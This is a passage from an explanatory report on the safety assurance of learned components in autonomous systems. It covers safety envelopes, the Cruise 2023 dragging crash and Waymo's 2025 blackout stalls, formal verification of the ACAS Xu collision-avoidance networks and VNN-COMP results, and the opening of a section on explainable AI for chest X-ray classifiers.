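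They tested the design in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in clear daylight and without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with the obstacle in the next lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
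|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

With lane information, the car completed far more routes, though it still took over 40% longer than the unprotected network. The researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the runs did not test incorrect detection, the case in which the new design is weaker. The network in CARLA also could not accept a request for a new plan, so they tested that link separately in nuPlan, another simulator, and no single system has yet used both links. In nuPlan, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner began changing lanes before the safety layer had to brake.

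Lazarus and colleagues, whose work the 2022 review also covers, used reinforcement learning to set the boundaries of the envelope itself. None of their simulated drones left its envelope, even in strong wind. But Silva Neto and colleagues object that the study does not address whether the learned model is safe, so developers would have to assure that model before relying on the envelope.

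## Fail-safe design: the Cruise crash and the San Francisco blackout

Safety envelopes for cars mostly work by braking, on the assumption that a stopped car is safe. Fail-safe design depends on this assumption even more, because a driverless car usually responds to a failure by stopping.

Two incidents in San Francisco show where the assumption fails. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped, then pulled over out of traffic, dragging her along the road. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars waited at them for advice from staff who could not answer every request.

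### From fault to safe state

A fail-safe system has to detect the fault or limit, choose a fallback, carry it out with whatever still works, and then stay safe until someone takes over. If a car's front camera fails on a motorway, for example, the car may be able to reach the hard shoulder using its other sensors. Once there, it needs to warn other drivers and alert its operator, because a passenger may decide to get out.

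A driverless car's minimal risk condition is the state it tries to reach. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the lowest possible. J3016 is also not presented as a safety standard.

The best stopping place depends on what the car can still do. Cruise (2024) ranked its cars' malfunctions into five "degraded states", each with its own fallback.

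| State | Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift, then go for service |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the roadside and park |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system lost, backup working | Slow down gradually, steer clear of places such as junctions, and park |
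| 5 | Main driving system lost completely | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The fallbacks become cruder as the car loses abilities, and a car in the fifth state may stop in the middle of traffic. The scheme works only if the car detects the malfunction and assesses its severity correctly.

### Systems that cannot stop

A fail-safe system gives up its normal function to reach a safe state, whereas a fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because the aircraft can't stop safely in mid-air. If one flight computer fails, another has to control the aircraft until it lands. A driverless car has to be fail-operational only for the seconds it takes to pull over, during which it still needs steering, brakes and power.

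Engineers usually achieve this through redundancy, using more than one component for the same job. Suppose two components each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if a tenth of the failures come from a cause that disables both components, such as a shared power supply, that cause alone will disable the pair once in 10,000 uses. The pair then fails about a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent, and adding a third component with the same power supply would hardly reduce that rate.

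The same problem can occur with aircraft engines. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but in January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet shortly after it left New York. The pilots had to land on the Hudson River.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

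Learned components may be even more alike, because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a reason not to treat agreement between learned models as independent confirmation, although it does not give a failure rate for two pedestrian detectors. A camera network and a radar that uses no learned software should share fewer failures, though heavy rain can still affect both.

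### How a learned component notices its limits

A conventional fault monitor checks for problems such as a dead sensor or a late signal. It may miss a neural network's mistakes, because the network returns an answer for any image, however unfamiliar. Developers therefore add a measure of how much to trust each answer.

The simplest measure is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and the monitor flags an image if the highest score is too low. However, a network can give a very high score to an image unlike any in its training data. An out-of-distribution detector can instead compare the network's internal representation of an image with those of the training images, and flag the image if the difference is too large. A monitor can also use several networks trained from different starting points and treat disagreement between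 them as a sign of uncertainty, but this misses any error that the networks share.

All these methods need a threshold, and each threshold trades missed warnings against false alarms. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar images would produce 360 false alarms an hour, too many for the car to stop each time. Developers can require several flagged images in a row, but the car will react later to a real problem, and the detector may still flag every image of an odd-looking but harmless scene.

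Unfamiliar images are hardest to detect when they resemble familiar ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, by comparing images from familiar and unfamiliar categories in pairs. A standard network's basic confidence score was higher for the familiar image in about 85% of pairs when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, and in 76% when they were similar to it. Random guessing would be right in 50% of pairs.

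A system can abstain, or withhold its answer, when its confidence is too low. Abstention should be tested separately, since a more capable model is not necessarily better at it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that included some without a knowable answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The study did not test driving systems, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a car would fail to recognize its own limits.

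Abstention also means that something else must decide. In a driverless car, this may be a simpler controller, like the backups used in safety envelopes, or a person in an office. Robotaxi companies call the human help "remote assistance". The car sends a question, usually with video, and an employee replies, often without steering the car. In both San Francisco incidents, the outcome depended on when the cars waited for this help.

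### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The main evidence about the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did. Koopman combined their findings into a single timeline, but he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

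Shortly before 9:30 pm, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman had begun to cross on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the first impact. The Nissan's driver fled.

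The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

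After the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software recognised her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The Cruise car then braked for an unidentified object and hit her at 18.6 mph.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent considered a human driver unlikely to react that fast. Yet it also wrote in its summary that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the braking calculation.

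The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with the woman underneath. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over according to the type of collision, and it wrongly classified this one as a side impact. The software located an impact from the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. But the woman was too low and too close to the front of the car for its LiDAR sensors to detect most of her. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore classed the collision as less severe and selected a stop in the outermost lane.

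According to Exponent, the software's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The error was in the software's estimate of her position, so a better pedestrian classifier would not have been enough if the software still placed her beside the car.

A second error then made the car move. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

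The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. A much simpler check on the wheels ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion, one wheel turned differently from the others, and the mismatch put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Without this check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked after the car's perception had failed, even though the wheel sensors could not show what was wrong.

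Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car carried out its fallback much as Cruise had designed it, but it acted on a false description of the situation. Checks for broken parts could not have prevented this, and they had nothing to detect until the wheel slipped.

The crash also shows that the right safe state depends on what has happened. Moving out of traffic is sensible after most minor faults, but after hitting a person, the car should stay still until someone has established where that person is. Koopman argues that software should never move a car after a collision while the position of any nearby pedestrian is uncertain. In this crash, the software had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away moments before the car hit something, which was a strong reason to stay still.

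Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman suspects Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised them for blocking traffic, including an incident that August when a line of cars stopped in the North Beach district. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic.

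Safety after the final stop also depended on people. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. When rescuers arrived, they had to use the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It said Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. It also found that Cruise tried to show officials a full video, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not mention the dragging unless asked. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. Cruise later recalled 950 cars.

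### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Koopman's advice to wait for a person works only if someone is available. The problem with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout was that they waited for people.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm that it may proceed, and it stays put until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution early in its deployment, and that it had worked in smaller outages.

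That Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The company's filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026), describes how the system became overloaded. Some signals were out by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

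Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals but also describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.

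Waymo warns that the total does not measure its cars' effect on traffic. The total includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. That is fair, but Waymo has not published the length and location of each stop, which would let others measure the effect.

The system failed for a reason similar to the problem with redundant components. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, about eight will need it at once, so 20 assistants will almost always be enough. If a blackout raises the share to 10%, about 83 cars will need help at once. If the assistants then receive 50 requests a minute but can answer only 40, after 20 minutes 200 cars will be in the queue, and a car joining it will wait five minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many assistants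 serve its fleet.

Stopped cars can also block cars that have received an answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

### Effects on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the delays affected other people. The agency, which runs the city's streets and public transport, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency. Seven of the reports describe Waymo cars blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

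The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with its work. One stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach an active fire. The third was in the way at the substation, where firefighters arrived at 2:20 pm and had to move it to make room for more units. The surge in requests came at 5 pm, so it cannot explain every obstruction. At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

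Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers made 31 calls, totalling more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold. One stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline should have been the backup when remote assistance failed to move a car, but the same event overwhelmed both. SFMTA also describes an earlier warning from June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

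Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. The city received most of its reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm. The cars had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the dark junctions, and Waymo's facilities had lost power. A fleet operator needs a way to bring hundreds of cars to a safe place at once, under the same conditions that caused the trouble.

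### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests for confirmation that its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests. An automatic alert warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so that it can respond earlier. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved training for hotline staff and introduced a system for handling urgent problems first. It apologised for the disruption but would not say when it would have more staff to answer requests.

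The fix addresses the cause that Waymo identified, but it removes some human checks when traffic is unusually disorderly. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without these checks, although Waymo has not said how many crossings involved a confirmation. The fix also applies only to dark signals. An earthquake could damage roads and create many kinds of obstacle at once, and cars might need help with all of them while the mobile network is down. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December blackout also disrupted mobile networks, though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

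Koopman told Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that programming a car to stop and ask for help when uncertain is common practice, but "if you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. A car that depends on an answer from a person can't be more reliable than the office that provides it, so developers would have to assure the office's staffing, software and communication links along with the car.

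San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, with joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the state that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and how it would communicate with riders. On 14 August, the staff approved the company's expansion into more of northern and southern California, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled this objection outside the scope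 of their review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They left it to the DMV to judge whether the cars operate safely on public roads.

The approval therefore does not establish that Waymo's fix would work in another blackout. Data on later stops could help show whether it would, but when Waymo released the December figures, it maintained that the stoppage data in its regular reports to the commission should stay confidential.

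## White-box analysis: proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

White-box analysis uses a neural network's weights to determine how the network can behave. Its strictest form, formal verification, covers every input in a stated range, tested or not. A proof about a network must account for thousands or millions of learned weights, whereas proofs about safety envelopes such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety concern short rules written by people.

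### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research uses the same small networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. They come from work on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

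ACAS Xu's developers worked out the best advisory for a very large number of situations in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental replacement made of 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

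The networks were an early prototype, and there is no public evidence that any fielded version of ACAS Xu uses them.

A network can give better advice than the table in situations between the table's entries, but it can also be badly wrong there. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about two per million encounters under the simulated conditions.

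### How a proof works

The ACAS Xu networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two such neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the safety requirement is that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that y is at most 2, which neither proves nor refutes the requirement. The two neurons can't both output 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method doesn't account for this.

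Such a result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some it cannot. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does the network. If part of the set violates the requirement, a more precise calculation is needed.

One way to get it is to split the inputs by the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof. Branch and bound repeats these steps, calculating bounds and splitting any case where they are too loose. The search also ends if it finds a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the requirement.

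Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both neurons gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which proves the requirement without splitting. The best verifiers today pass linear bounds like these through the whole network and combine them with branch and bound.

In larger networks, every neuron whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so a verifier could face up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of these cases. But Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

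### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for a counterexample to the property. It treats the network as a system of linear equations and at first allows neurons to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

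The researchers checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved |
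| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in a particular region | 1 for each check | All proved |

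Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and timed out on five. One of the single-network checks took about 50 hours.

The 35 refutations of the second property arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable. They had written a stricter property than they needed, even though the system has only five inputs.

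Reluplex refuted the "weak left" property by finding an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. This confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it makes the same choice for every input whose components each differ from those of x by at most δ. At one of the five inputs they tested, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those within δ of the chosen input.

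### What verifiers can do now

Developers of verification tools compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025, eight teams took part, on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

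The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy benchmark. The 2026 version combined the ten properties with the 45 networks to give 186 queries, including all five on which Reluplex had timed out. Three tools solved every query, each within the 116-second limit. One of them, PyRAT, completed each of the first 45 proofs in under three seconds, not counting start-up time. Faster hardware and better algorithms both contributed to the improvement.

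Verifiers can also handle much larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGGNet-16 under time limits averaging 20 minutes per property, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a few pixels.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of 200 images within the limit of 100 seconds per query, even though each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range.

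### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is itself a complicated program that can make mistakes, and a false proof could be worse than none because developers may stop looking for the fault. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These totals combine false proofs with a less dangerous error, counterexamples that failed the organisers' check.

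α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches would probably miss. PyRAT and Vibecheck, which came third and second, had none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, using an AI coding tool to write the program. Its record is encouraging, but a clean record in a competition is black-box evidence about the verifier, not a proof that it is correct.

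The competition can also miss false proofs. Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance, so the organisers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

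The long-term remedy is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which the organisers hope to require eventually. Until then, developers can run several verifiers on the same query, although tools that use similar methods may produce the same errors.

### From one network to two aircraft

Every ACAS Xu property in the table above concerns a single decision by one network, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of decisions. The system issues an advisory, the aircraft begins to turn, and the positions and angles change. The system then uses the new positions and angles to choose its next advisory, often with a different one of the 45 networks. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop, and proving it safe requires a mathematical model of how both aircraft move.

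Closed-loop reachability starts with a set of possible situations and, step by step, calculates sets that contain every situation that could follow. If no set includes a collision, the system is safe in the model. Over-approximation is a bigger problem here because errors accumulate from one step to the next. If the network advises a weak turn in some of a set's situations and a strong turn in others, the analysis has to follow both possibilities, and ten such steps in a row may produce 1,024 sequences.

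*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability to verify two complete systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Both were simplified, open-source examples inspired by early versions of ACAS X, so the proofs do not apply to the real systems.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports a proof that a system controlled by the ACAS Xu networks is safe from 90.3% of its possible starting situations. The researchers divided these situations into small regions and subdivided those for which the first proof attempt failed. The computation took about 12 days. The other 9.7% of situations remained undecided, since they could include both real collisions and safe encounters for which the bounds were too loose. The researchers suggested that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller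 in these situations, as in the Simplex architecture.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) went further and found actual collisions. The researchers worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them, rounding positions and speeds to keep the number of cases finite. They refined the rounding until they found encounters in which the aircraft also collided in the original, unrounded system, even under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight.

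The two results are compatible because the collisions may start in situations that the earlier study left undecided or did not consider. Together, they are strong evidence against using the single-network properties as a safety argument. Although verifiers can now decide all 186 ACAS Xu queries within minutes, the networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision. The single-network proofs remain useful for finding faults, but none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart.

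### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train the network in a way that makes proofs easier. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs on the training images, and certified training also penalises the network when its calculated bounds allow a wrong answer for a slightly changed image. In the two-neuron example, certified training would penalise the interval bound of 2, even though y never exceeds 1, and so favour weights for which simple bounds are tight.

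Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 with ten categories and TinyImageNet with 200. Each network classified 10,000 test images. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no permitted change to the pixels would change the network's classification.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
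|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The loss of accuracy is large. Networks trained only for accuracy can exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, while the network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. A pedestrian detector with that error rate would be too unreliable to use, even if its correct answers were proven to withstand such changes.

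The wider network was slightly more accurate than the narrower one, but α,β-CROWN could prove less about it. If every undecided image were robust, the wider network would reach about 75% and the narrower one about 73%. The wider network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify.

Another option is to use a simpler model, such as a decision tree, whose rules a reviewer can follow from input to output. In their 2022 review of 144 core studies, Silva Neto and colleagues found only two explicitly about developing safety-critical AI with decision trees, compared with 78 on neural networks or deep learning. Trees are a realistic choice when the inputs are a few meaningful measurements, but much less so when they are camera images.

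### Images, sensors and rounding errors

The ACAS Xu properties could be specified because the networks' inputs are physical quantities. A rule such as "if the other aircraft is near and on the left, turn right" translates directly into limits on distances and angles. Another example is the set of networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to VNN-COMP, which estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Their required properties include limits on the estimate for given ranges of sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 queries.

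Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so proofs about image networks mostly concern local robustness, which is a much weaker property than safety. A detector that reports an empty road for every image is perfectly robust but misses every pedestrian. Even for a good detector, robustness around one photograph is no evidence that it will detect a person in an unusual pose or in fog.

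Robustness checks are still useful for finding weaknesses. VNN-COMP includes three networks for recognising traffic signs, two of which are over 95% accurate on German signs. For 36 of the 45 queries about the three networks, α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the network's classification. It did not prove robustness for any of the other nine.

Some researchers try to state more meaningful properties by describing how the image arises. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second network generates a camera image from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier can then check whether the estimated distance stays close to the true one over a range of distances and surroundings. The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a refutation may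 result from a generated image that shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

Another benchmark calculates how an indoor scene changes when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries, though the movements are tiny, some only a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs for larger movements would be far more useful for a robot, but they would have to cover a much larger set of images.

A proof about the network also leaves out the sensors. Verifiers can partly address this by including measurement errors in the input range. For example, if a distance sensor is accurate to within 50 metres, a proof can cover every distance within 50 metres of the measured one. This works only if the sensor stays within the assumed error, and it does not help when the sensor fails to detect the other aircraft.

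The network's output on a real computer can also differ from that of the mathematical model. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Verifiers are also subject to rounding errors. Reluplex monitored its errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this did not guarantee correct proofs.

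Some tools now account for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU. The VNN-COMP organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because the tolerance allowed in earlier years meant a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Rounding matters most when an output lies very close to the limit, so developers can reduce the risk by proving a property with some margin.

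### Counting active neurons

For networks too large to verify, some researchers hoped to use the internal structure to judge the quality of tests instead. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2020), a review of 83 papers, lists test completeness among the five main research themes. The best-known measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. Researchers proposed it as a replacement for code coverage.

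Like code coverage, neuron coverage can be high after very few tests. In the two-neuron example, the inputs 1 and −1 activate both neurons and give full coverage, but they provide no direct evidence about the inputs in between.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage on image networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated sets of test images with increasing coverage and found that sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and contained less natural images. Low coverage may still show that a set of tests is too narrow, but these results give developers little reason to treat high coverage as evidence of safety.

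## Explainable AI: chest X-ray classifiers that relied on the wrong cues

Formal verification can prove that small changes to an X-ray will not alter a network's diagnosis, but the diagnosis may still depend on something other than the patient's lungs. Explainable AI is meant to show people what an output depended on, so that they can find faults that do not show up in test scores.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites two examples. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications. Hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, so they did better in the data. The model could score well on other patients from the same hospitals, but using it to decide who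 needed less care would have endangered patients with asthma.

Silva Neto and colleagues see explanations as a way to review the inner workings of learned components, as is normal for conventional software. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, call explainable AI fundamental to meeting the requirements of automated driving. But according to *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), the benefits of explainable AI still had to be proven in practice.

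### Readable models and added explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight for asthma lowers the predicted risk, a doctor can see this and question it.

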